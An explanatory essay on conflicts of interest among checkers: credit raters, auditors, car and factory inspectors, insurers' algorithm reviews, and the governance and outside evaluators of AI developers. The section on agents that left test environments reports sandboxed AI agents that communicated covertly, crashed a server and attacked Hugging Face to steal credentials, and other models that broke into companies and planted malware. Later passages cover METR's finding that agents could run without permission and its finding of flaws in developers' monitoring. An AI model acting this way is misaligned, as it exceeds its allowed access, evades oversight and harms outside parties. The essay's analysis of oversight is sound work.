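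Two rating agencies have disputed a Columbia Business School study that found more losses among privately rated bonds. KBRA, which issues many private ratings, challenges it in *Private Credit*, and Morningstar DBRS called it "severely flawed", according to The Royal Gazette. Both have a commercial interest in the dispute, but the study is limited because its data do not identify which agency rated each bond that lost money. A few lenient agencies could therefore account for much of the result.

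Egan-Jones, a rating agency paid by investors, shows a similar pattern in its ordinary corporate ratings. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that it tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields, which suited investors who wanted more income without holding more capital. An insurer that buys such a rating is both the agency's customer and the party whose risk the regulator wants to measure, so the agency is again paid by a party it helps to check, even though the bond's issuer pays nothing.

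### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed

American companies also choose and pay their auditors. *Accounting's Big Lie*, a report by the campaign group Project On Government Oversight, gives the example of Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron. Andersen earned $25 million a year from the audit and another $27 million from other services, and expected the total to reach $100 million. While auditing the 1997 accounts, Andersen proposed corrections that would have cut Enron's annual profit from $105 million to $54 million. Enron refused, and Andersen approved the accounts anyway.

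An audit client can provide little of a firm's revenue and still be crucial to the career of the partner who signs the report. Enron's fees were less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm could have survived without them, but the career of David Duncan, the partner in charge, depended heavily on Enron.

Enron collapsed in 2001, and Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act the next year. The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audit firms and can punish them.

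| Safeguard | What the Act requires | What it left in place |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting limits | Auditors may not sell audit clients certain services, such as bookkeeping | They may still sell most tax advice if the audit committee approves |
| Partner rotation | The lead partner must leave the audit after five years | The firm can keep the client indefinitely |
| Audit committees | Directors independent of management hire and supervise the auditor | The company still pays |
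| Public overseer | The PCAOB inspects a selection of each firm's audits | Companies still choose their auditors |

The PCAOB gets most of its money from a compulsory charge on listed companies. This is a form of pooled funding, because no audit firm hires or pays its own inspector.

### What research finds about each change

Financial reporting seems to have improved after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. *SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014) reviewed more than 120 papers on the Act and reported surveys in which well-informed people saw benefits. The Act's costs fell most heavily on small companies but declined over time. It is hard to prove that the Act caused the improvement, because it applied to almost all listed companies at once, soon after scandals that would have made many auditors more careful anyway.

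Studies of auditors' consulting fees have reached different conclusions. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002), in *The Relation Between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management*, found that companies that bought more consulting from their auditors were more likely to report profits that just met or beat analysts' forecasts, which can be a sign of manipulated accounts. In *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (2002), DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam studied companies in financial distress, whose auditors are supposed to warn investors if the business may not survive. Auditors who earned more from consulting were no less likely to give the warning. DeFond and colleagues thought the risk of lawsuits and a damaged reputation outweighed the fees.

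Companies decide how much consulting to buy, so those that buy a lot may differ in other ways that could explain either result. Comparisons of fees are also limited because every client in these studies could dismiss its auditor. If that threat biased all the auditors about equally, those with small consulting fees would look no more independent than those with large ones. Client payment in general could therefore do substantial harm even if studies find little harm from consulting fees.

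The evidence on partner rotation is more encouraging. *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (Lennox, Wu and Zhang, 2014) used Chinese records of the corrections that auditors required before companies published their accounts. Corrections were more frequent in a departing partner's last year and in her successor's first. The departing partner probably took more care because someone was about to examine her work. The increase after the handover may have come from the successor noticing what her predecessor had overlooked.

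The Sarbanes-Oxley Act gave audit committees the formal power to hire and dismiss auditors, with less certain results. Cohen, Krishnamoorthy and Wright (2010) interviewed 30 experienced auditors for *Corporate Governance in the Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Era*. The auditors described committees as more active and better informed than before the Act, but said that managers still strongly influenced hiring and dismissal.

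The PCAOB's inspections are easier to study because they reached different audit firms and their clients at different times. After the inspections reached a company, investors reacted more strongly to its earnings announcements and traded more in response to its annual reports, which suggests that they trusted the figures more. This is not direct evidence that the figures had become more accurate, but investors have a financial reason to judge accuracy carefully.

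Inspections lose much of their value if the audit firm knows which files the inspectors will open. POGO reports that KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019 after senior staff obtained confidential information about which of its audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. Several accountants were convicted or pleaded guilty in related cases.

The overseer may also face political pressure. The PCAOB must inspect the largest audit firms, in practice six, every year and publish its findings. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be* (2026) asks whether the board or the SEC, which supervises it, is now softening reports on the most influential of these firms. Investors cannot tell from the published totals alone whether a fall in reported faults reflects better audits or more lenient inspectors.

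### The SEC's review of its independence rules

The SEC eased its rules on auditors' conflicts of interest in 2020 and began considering further changes in late 2025. *Auditor independence*, an article in The Dig, a newsletter critical of the large audit firms, follows the review through interviews in the Wall Street Journal. In December 2025, the SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, said there was "nothing in the works to loosen" the rules. In May 2026, he said the PCAOB should withdraw its separate independence rules and rely on the SEC's, which the SEC might revise over the following year.

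One reason for the review is that large audit firms have formed alliances with AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, to sell the AI companies' software to consulting clients. An auditor is not allowed to have a direct business relationship with a company it audits, but this rule is harder to apply when an audit firm's business partner relies on one of the firm's audit clients to deliver a service. Hohl also wanted companies to have more audit firms to choose from, and mentioned private equity investors, who have been buying accounting firms.

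PCAOB rules forbid auditors from charging audit clients for tax services based on the result, for example as a share of the tax saved. Such a fee gives the auditor a stake in tax figures that her own firm has to check. According to the Journal, it is unclear whether the SEC's own rules would prevent these fees if the PCAOB withdrew. The studies that found little harm from consulting fees did not test fees tied to results, so they do not show that such fees would be safe.

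### Car inspections and factory audits

Drivers in New York State choose a private garage to test their car's emissions. They want to pass because a failure can mean an expensive repair. An inspector can help by testing a cleaner car in place of the customer's. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel analysed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages and found that garages with more competitors nearby passed cars at considerably higher rates.

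Garages with more local competitors were more likely to lose a customer after failing her car, which gave them a direct reason to be lenient, though areas with many garages might also have cleaner cars. Limits on the price of a test may have increased the leniency, because garages that could not charge less could compete by passing more cars.

Inspectors also adapt to their employers. Pierce and Snyder (2008), in *Ethical Spillovers in Firms*, followed inspectors who worked at more than one garage and found that they adjusted their pass rates to each garage's norms. In the Gujarat trial, the same audit firm likewise reported differently under different terms. Replacing a lenient inspector would therefore achieve little if the garage gave her successor the same reasons to be lenient.

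Clothing and electronics brands commission audits of working conditions at their suppliers' factories, and either the brand or the factory pays. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), Short, Toffel and Hugill studied nearly 17,000 such audits. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid, when the same individual had audited the factory before, and when the team had less experience or training.

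Payment may not explain the whole difference, because factories that pay for their own audits may have better conditions to begin with or more say in who carries them out. A brand that pays for an audit also has conflicting interests. It may want to find abuses before journalists do, but a bad report could force it to give up a cheap supplier.

### Choosing, paying and re-checking

S&P's switch in 1974 to charging bond issuers is the clearest case of a change in payer with little else changing. Ratings rose only modestly and may have become more informative. The insurers' private ratings show that changing who pays does not help if the new payer also wants a favourable answer. A neutral payer must lose when the checker is wrong, or at least gain nothing from a lenient report. Pooled funding can meet the second condition, but the pool's managers may have little reason to care about the quality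 of the work.

The power to choose the checker probably matters more than the fee, though no study here varied that power alone. Drivers in New York paid for their tests everywhere, but garages were more lenient where drivers had more garages to choose from. Bond issuers could not stop S&P and Moody's from rating ordinary corporate bonds, and estimated ratings inflation for those bonds was small or absent. Issuers had more control over who rated structured products, where ratings failed most seriously, but those products were also harder to rate.

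Stein and colleagues expect auditors to seek reappointment whoever selects them. Auditors can earn it by being lenient if the company chooses them, or by doing good work if a public body chooses them and can recognise good work. If the public body can't, auditors may do just as well by writing reports that cause its officials no trouble.

Re-checking can show how well a checker did the job, and it has some effect even when the client still chooses and pays the checker. Investors put more weight on company accounts after the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, began inspecting auditors, although companies still chose and paid them. Rotating the partner who leads an audit also works partly as a re-check, because the new partner reads the old files. But a re-check covers only a sample, and its findings need to have consequences for the checker. US insurance regulators have been able to contest credit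 ratings they consider unreasonable only since January 2026. Before then, they could read an agency's reasoning for a private rating but had to accept the rating.

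## Companies that supervise AI systems they earn from

Rating agencies and auditors are at least separate from the companies they check. At an AI developer, the people who decide whether a model is ready usually work for the company, own part of it or sit on its board. What they would lose from a delay depends on how the company is set up, and OpenAI and Anthropic are set up in nearly opposite ways.

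### Who can stop a release

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. Its business is now a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must consider a stated mission as well as shareholders' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even when the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that Delaware's attorney general secured this power in the 2025 restructuring. She also secured a rule barring the company's directors from considering stockholders' financial interests in safety and security decisions.

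The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board, while the other nine Foundation directors also sit on the company's. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of lawyers and campaigners critical of the restructuring, found that six of the ten Foundation directors had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Three run companies that are OpenAI customers, and a fourth, board chair Bret Taylor, runs a company that builds chatbots on OpenAI's models. Sam Altman, the chief executive, told the US Senate in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, but he has invested in some of its partners and suppliers. A director whose business depends on OpenAI's newest model could lose money if its release were delayed, even without owning OpenAI shares.

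Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, gives much of the power over its board to the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), which it filed with the SEC before selling shares to the public in November, describes "financially disinterested trustees" who generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that, under the filing, the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. They cannot stop a model themselves and would have to choose directors willing to overrule the executives.

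Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly control a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. This share pays them nothing, but each founder also owns about 240 million ordinary shares, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Two of the founders, Dario and Daniela Amodei, are also executives and directors.

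Google DeepMind, which is part of Alphabet, has no comparable foundation or trust. Its leaders spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, but Google ended the talks in 2021, according to the Wall Street Journal. Internal councils review DeepMind's models. The reviewers work for a company that profits from those models, and Alphabet pays many of its employees partly in shares. But Alphabet also earns a great deal from advertising, so delaying one model should affect its share price less than it would at a company that sells only AI.

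### A foundation with a stake and a trust without one

When the restructuring closed in October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation owned 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion. OpenAI then raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. Not For Private Gain calculates that if all that money bought new shares, the Foundation's stake fell to 22.3% but rose in value to about $190 billion.

Suppose the safety committee is considering a delay that would reduce OpenAI's value by 1%, or $8.5 billion. The Foundation would lose about $1.9 billion on paper, nearly twice the minimum it planned to spend on grants in a year. If a similar delay reduced Anthropic's value by $8.5 billion, its trustees would lose nothing. Each Anthropic founder owns about 1.4% of the company, judging by share counts in Lichtenberg's article, and would lose about $120 million. The founders have pledged to give away 80%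 of their equity, which would reduce each founder's loss on the shares they keep to about $24 million, though they may also care how much they can give away.

The Foundation's directors cannot spend its gains on themselves. They are in a similar position to the mayor of Monroeville, whom the US Supreme Court disqualified because his village depended on the fines he imposed. The Foundation funds work on curing diseases, among other causes, so a director could sincerely believe that an earlier release would do more good.

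OpenAI presents the Foundation's stake as an advantage. *Our structure* describes it as "aligning long-term incentives around impact and growth", and OpenAI said in an earlier statement that the nonprofit's resources would grow with the company. The Foundation would also lose about $95 billion if an accident halved OpenAI's value. But if a model caused $5 trillion of damage, OpenAI's owners would bear only 17% of the harm, even if the company had to give its entire $852 billion value to the victims.

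The Foundation also holds a warrant that entitles it to additional shares if OpenAI's share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years, with more shares the further the price exceeds that level. The warrant pays nothing if the price is only five times higher or if the company collapses. The Foundation therefore has some reason to prefer a gamble with a small chance of enormous growth over slower, safer growth. The warrant probably has little effect on decisions about whether to delay a model by a month.

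Anthropic's design removes the trustees' financial stake but gives them less direct power over releases.

| | OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Stake in the company | About 22%, plus a warrant | None |
| Power over the company's board | Appoints and can replace every director | Elects and can remove a majority |
| Direct power over releases | Its safety committee can halt them | None |
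| Members who were also company directors in autumn 2026 | Nine of ten | None of four |

The Trust's disinterested trustees must also fill all four of their places on the seven-seat board for their appointees to hold a majority. In early October 2026, they had filled only three, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. With six directors, a vote could end in a tie, which the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would then decide.

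Other people can also limit what the trustees do. According to Anthropic, existing trustees choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic", so the company has some influence over who supervises it. AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks AI companies' safety practices, warned early on that stockholders could apparently overrule the Trust. After reading the S-1, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees, who have tied much of their own wealth to the company, could still do so together. The full trust agreement was not public in October, so outsiders could not easily judge how secure the trustees' position was.

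Overseers with no financial stake may also do the job badly. Fortune (2026) describes a paper on the "Ben & Jerry's risk". When Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000, it accepted independent directors who could override it to protect the brand's social mission and who chose their own successors. The paper warns that such guardians could harm both investors and the mission. A trustee who loses nothing from delays, whether necessary or pointless, has no financial reason to tell them apart, much like the overseers on flat pay in the economic models. Mowshowitz worries instead that the Trust looks like a good body for corporate governance but lacks a focus on AI safety. If he is right, its members might defer to the executives on technical questions.

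### Employees with equity

Directors can have the legal power to act and still be unable to use it. OpenAI's board fired Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. He returned four days later, after an employee revolt and heavy pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to quit over Altman's removal, which had put in doubt a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. Many of them were about to sell shares in that deal, but this does not prove that they acted for money. They may also have admired Altman or distrusted a board that barely explained itself. An independent review attributed his removal to a breakdown in trust with the board, so the episode did not test whether directors could stop a dangerous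 model. It does suggest that a board would struggle to impose a long halt if most of the staff opposed it.

In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it. Anyone who refused could lose vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly, refused to sign even though the equity made up about 85% of his family's wealth. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he was embarrassed, had not known about the provision, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Vox then published company documents that contained such provisions and carried his signature. OpenAI dropped the terms and told former employees it would not enforce them.

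These agreements are better evidence of financial pressure than shareholdings alone, because OpenAI tied people's equity to what they said. A former safety researcher with $2 million in vested equity would have had to risk that money to speak freely. But nobody knows how many warnings the agreements suppressed. Some people who signed may have had nothing critical to say, and Kokotajlo spoke up despite the risk. He kept his equity after OpenAI changed its policy.

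Employees still raise concerns that could cost them money. In November 2026, Axios reported that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. If they own shares, a halt could make them poorer, which makes their concern more credible. But talking to a reporter is easier than stopping a project, and the report does not show whether staff with less equity were more worried. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back, and that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe.

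### Releases that came late or early

Kolter testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, that OpenAI's safety committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more information had held up other models. He reported no pushback. A committee whose parent owns almost a quarter of the company can therefore act against its short-term financial interest. OpenAI has not published the reasons for the delays or their length, so outsiders cannot tell whether a committee without a stake would have asked for more.

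The committee may lack the means to find out when a delay is necessary. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee had its own staff. The restructuring agreements required a second director to sit only on the Foundation's board by late October 2026. As of September, OpenAI had not named one, and the two directors it added in July had joined both boards.

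Other releases appear to have been rushed. In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of its GPT-4o model into a single week to meet a launch date, and had invited staff to a launch party before finishing the tests. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and did not publish the document describing its safety tests until weeks later. Both cases suggest that commercial deadlines influenced how safety teams worked, but neither shows that a longer review would have stopped a model from being approved.

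Developers also write many of the rules they apply. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, last updated in April 2025, sets out when the company considers a model safe enough to release. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with Californian and European law. Not For Private Gain considers the new framework weaker. The older one commits OpenAI to working with outside testers, but the new one says only that the company "may solicit and obtain input". The older framework also applies to models used inside the company, while the new one mostly covers publicly released models.

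The difference matters because a California law, SB 53, lets the state fine a developer up to $1 million each time it breaches the framework it adopts under the law. This gives developers a reason to promise less, although OpenAI has also kept the older framework in force. The fine is small compared with a large developer's revenue. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or $1 million about every eight minutes.

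In August 2026, OpenAI paused some training and testing of its Astra models, which probably cost it money. It had judged that the models might have critical cyber capabilities, and it paused the work until it could move it to more secure systems. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August. Not For Private Gain credits the company for slowing down but objects that OpenAI was inventing safeguards as it needed them, because its framework did not yet cover how to protect a model that capable. The pause also came soon after a very public failure, when the risk to OpenAI's reputation was unusually high.

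### Agents that left their test environments

That failure began during cybersecurity tests. OpenAI was running about 1,200 AI agents, each in a sandbox meant to isolate it from other agents and the internet. From 12 May, agents working on separate tasks exchanged messages on an improvised message board. An OpenAI team noticed the messages that month but did not understand what they meant.

On 27 June, staff investigating suspicious activity linked it to the tests, but advised that stopping the tests "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI's repair also erased the message board, and the company resumed the cyber tests three days later. The agents found another way to communicate, and around 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They stole internal credentials and copied private code. OpenAI took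 a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had announced the attack and reported it to the police.

The advice of 27 June is the closest thing to a recorded decision by an overseer not to stop a system. Stopping would have delayed work on a model that OpenAI intended to sell, so the company had a conflict of interest. But the staff may simply have underestimated the danger, and no public record shows that a launch date or anyone's shares affected their advice. There is also no public record that such interests affected OpenAI's decision about monitoring. The company had tools that read its models' reasoning for signs of trouble, and has admitted that these "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". Someone may have been saving money or time, or may have assumed that a sandbox made monitoring unnecessary. Internal messages about deadlines could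 help settle the question, as could a comparison with how the same staff handled warnings when no release was due.

Anthropic also had failures, even though its trustees have no financial stake. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched its records and discovered that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier, because a contractor had accidentally connected a test environment to the internet. The models stole data from one company and planted malware at another. The trustees elect directors and do not watch cyber tests, so their independence could not have made anyone notice sooner. The incidents are also too different for a fair comparison of the two companies' governance, because OpenAI's agents found and exploited an unknown software flaw, while Anthropic's models were given internet access by mistake.

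In *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) emphasise that the public knows about these incidents only because the companies disclosed them. Freedman runs an organisation that promotes independent verification of AI companies, and the article argues for a bill that would require it. Their point applies most clearly to Anthropic. OpenAI could not easily stay silent once Hugging Face had gone public, but nobody outside Anthropic appears to have connected its models to the earlier break-ins. Anthropic's disclosure shows that a developer will sometimes report a failure it could have hidden, but not how often developers stay silent.

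The incidents also expose a gap in powers that apply only to releases. One of the models in the Hugging Face attack was still in testing, so a committee that waited for a launch request would have acted too late. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) makes a similar point about models that developers use internally to build their successors. AI now writes at least 75% of new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot read code as fast as its models write it, and an OpenAI researcher admitted, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". A reviewer who insists on understanding a change slows her own team, so she has a reason to approve it unread even if she owns no shares.

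Bodkin and colleagues propose audits that would penalize teams for careless approval. An independent auditor would pick an important piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't, they would have to stop that work until they could. In an older experiment Bodkin and colleagues cite, people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more carefully. No developer has published results from such audits, and the auditor would need enough independence to fail a team with a deadline.

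### Does revenue make AI companies safer?

Anthropic has long argued that it needs to build and sell advanced models to study their dangers and influence the rest of the industry. Revenue pays for safety researchers, computing power and secure systems. A developer that stopped selling models would also leave its customers to rivals that might be less careful. An overseer who wants AI to be safe could therefore sincerely decide that her company should release a model.

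But the same reasoning can justify almost any release, and the company's bills make it more tempting. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing shows $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. That is more than six years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's total computing commitments at about $800 billion, but also reports that it had $131 billion on hand and took in more cash than it spent in the first half of the year. Anthropic could therefore afford a short halt. A trustee considering a long one would have to think about whether the company could survive it, even though she would lose none of her own money.

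Competition adds to the pressure. Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators even if other developers don't, but will slow the development of its most capable models only if the whole industry does. If every developer takes that position, none will slow down first, however its overseers are paid. Under a coordinated limit, each developer would lose less by stopping.

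Anthropic also warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Investors can respond by paying less for the shares or refusing to buy them. People who would suffer from such a catastrophe have no similar choice, so the warning does little to protect them.

### Doctors who approve an algorithm's denials

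Most companies that oversee AI did not build it. McCormack and colleagues interviewed 15 professionals, of whom six described a conflict between fairness and profitability and 13 complained that businesses were rushing to adopt AI without properly considering the risks. The evidence is more detailed for American health insurers, because patients can appeal when an insurer refuses to pay for their care. An insurer usually keeps more money when it denies a claim, and the doctor or nurse who could overrule its software works for the insurer.

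In March 2023, ProPublica and the Capitol Forum reported on PxDx, a system used by the insurer Cigna. The software compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of tests that Cigna considered acceptable for it and flagged any mismatch. A company doctor then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

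Cigna replied that the system speeds up payment for common, low-cost tests and doesn't prevent anyone from getting care, because the review happens after treatment. But a patient whose claim is denied may still have to pay the bill. Cigna itself estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal denials for one type of test, so it had little reason to expect anyone to discover a mistaken denial.

Cigna's doctors faced pressure even though they were salaried. In 2024, ProPublica reported that the company tracked how quickly its medical directors closed cases. One of them, Debby Day, said managers threatened to fire her for working too slowly. Cigna said it expected thorough and independent reviews. Speed targets like these do not explicitly reward denials, but they can encourage doctors to accept the software's recommendation, which is usually quicker than looking for a reason to reject it.

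In 2023, the health news site STAT reported that managers at a UnitedHealth subsidiary told staff to keep patients' stays in nursing homes and rehabilitation centres within 1% of the length predicted by nH Predict, software that estimates how long an older patient will need care. For a 20-day prediction, 1% is less than five hours. An employee who thought one patient needed an extra week would have had to shorten other patients' stays to meet the target. UnitedHealth says that the software is only a guide, and that its medical directors decide on coverage using the rules of Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people.

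Patients' families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. They claim that more than 90% of denials are overturned when patients appeal, but that only about 0.2% of patients do. If both figures are right, 10,000 denials lead to about 20 appeals and 18 reversals, while the other 9,980 patients go without care or pay for it themselves. The 90% figure cannot be applied to all denials, because patients with the strongest cases are probably the most likely to appeal. Doctors who do not work for the insurer could give a much better estimate of how many denials were wrong by reviewing a random sample of the remaining ones, as in the Gujarat back-checks.

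As UnitedHealth automated more of its reviews, its denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, a US Senate subcommittee reported in 2024. The software, the staff targets and ordinary cost-cutting could each have contributed. Still, the insurers' cases come closer than the AI developers' cases to showing that incentives changed decisions, because they involve a written target, a measured time per case and an outside body that reverses some of the decisions.

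The courts have not yet ruled on whether these reviews were lawful overall. In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth but let the families argue that it had broken its contractual promise that doctors and other clinical staff would make the decisions. The following month, a judge in California allowed part of a similar case against Cigna to continue.

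State legislators have concentrated on keeping a human in charge. Since January 2025, California has required a doctor or other qualified health professional to make any decision to deny care as medically unnecessary. Arizona's law, in force since July 2026, goes further by requiring a medical director to review each such denial individually and use independent medical judgement. Neither law sets a minimum time for a review, but an inspector could check compliance by comparing the insurer's time records with the length of the patients' files to see whether reviewers had time to read them.

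## Outside evaluators of AI and the rules proposed for their pay

Outside evaluators of frontier models usually work for organisations separate from the developer, unlike doctors who review denials for a health insurer, who are on its payroll. But evaluators can test an unreleased model only if its developer gives them access, and some charge the developer for the work. METR and Apollo Research, two of the best-known evaluators, have opposite policies on fees.

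### What evaluators take from developers

METR is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of advanced AI agents. It is funded mostly by donations, accepts no money from AI companies and turns down gifts from frontier developers' employees. It raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to METR's *Updates*. However, it accepts what it calls "significant free tokens" from developers. Tokens are the word fragments companies use to measure how much a customer uses a model, so METR gets free use of models that other customers pay for. If developers withdrew the tokens, METR would have to raise more money or run fewer tests.

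Apollo Research tests whether AI models scheme against their developers. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it argues that evaluators deserve fair pay and says it generally asks its clients to pay a market rate. It refuses fees that depend on the outcome and takes no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates, but its clients still decide whether to hire it again. It also keeps staff with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluation, which is stricter than the disclosure rule Brundage and colleagues propose for most auditors.

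In January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation with outside investors and would sell software for monitoring AI agents. It planned to start with companies at the forefront of building or using them, which could include developers whose models it evaluates. Apollo's ban on grants and investments would not rule out those sales, which would give it a reason to keep the developers happy, much as consulting work gave Arthur Andersen a reason to keep Enron happy. To protect its purpose, Apollo reserved board seats for directors independent of the company and its funders. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who risked his equity rather than promise not to criticise OpenAI.

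Larger commercial firms also evaluate AI systems. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as one of its evaluators, alongside METR and SecureBio. Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. A big consulting firm can avoid financial dependence more easily than a small specialist because it has many other clients. But the partner in charge may still depend on one client, as Andersen's partner did on Enron.

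Taxpayers fund government institutes such as Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), so these institutes do not need fees from developers. But CAISI has no power to regulate, as Daniel King of the think tank Foundation for American Innovation points out. It therefore probably still needs developers' cooperation to see unreleased models.

Evaluators and developers also hire from the same small group of experts. METR's *Careers* page lists base salaries "competitive with top AI labs", which makes it easier for staff to turn down a developer's job offer, though base salaries exclude equity. METR has also acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes this acknowledgement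 and argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably force METR to stop evaluating Anthropic.

### Evaluators' own rules on independence

METR helped write AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations published by the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) harshly criticises the forum and traces how people and money move between its members, the AI industry and charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much work on AI risk. For example, the head of one member, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that others have also attacked evaluators over effective altruism.

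Bak-Coleman's second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), lists gaps in AEF-1. The standard's employment check does not cover recent jobs, past consulting or pending job offers, so an evaluator could be negotiating for a job at the company whose model she is testing. It also lets an evaluator's donors keep their stakes in AI companies undisclosed, so a foundation whose wealth depends on a developer's shares could fund an evaluation of that developer without readers knowing about its stake.

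Ties of this kind establish a conflict of interest but do not prove bias, though Bak-Coleman calls the evaluations "clearly captured". Evidence of bias would be hard to find, because few people without ties to the industry have seen enough unreleased models to provide a comparison. Job offers would still be fairly easy to regulate, for instance by requiring evaluators to report them and wait a year before joining a company they had examined.

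### Why an unpaid evaluator can still be biased

METR itself provides the best evidence that access affects evaluators. METR examined whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. It concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but could not make such an operation highly robust. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they monitored those models. The companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR considered a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements.

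METR also described its concessions to the companies. Any company could leave silently before approving the use of its private information, and could redact or anonymise that information. METR mentioned the redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. Its need for "strong working relationships" with the companies affected how hard it pushed back on redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

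A careful writer might have cut those weak claims anyway, but METR mentions no similar test for flattering claims. A report can become too favorable if its authors double-check only the criticisms. METR stands by its conclusions, and readers know about these pressures only because METR disclosed them.

Letting developers leave silently could distort results even if every sentence in the report were accurate. Suppose ten developers join an assessment and three have serious weaknesses. If two of those three withdraw, the report covers eight developers and finds a serious weakness in one, or 12.5% instead of 30%. Readers of METR's report cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and left.

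An evaluator who takes no fee may have more to lose than one who does. Suppose donors give a nonprofit $10 million a year because it can examine unreleased models, and publishing a harsh finding raises its chance of losing that access by 10 percentage points. Publishing would then cost it $1 million on average. A consultant who charged $500,000 for the same test and faced the same added risk of losing the client would lose $50,000 on average. The nonprofit's staff may care more about safety than about its budget, but they could sincerely believe that keeping their access will do more good than stating one finding bluntly.

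METR has sometimes kept its access after reporting unwelcome findings. In March 2026 it reported that one of its researchers had found several new vulnerabilities in Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own agents, and in October Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. METR also reported vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring in October, and OpenAI signed a new agreement with it in November. However, a company can benefit from such a report by fixing the vulnerability. A finding that the company should not release its next model would be a harder test of the relationship.

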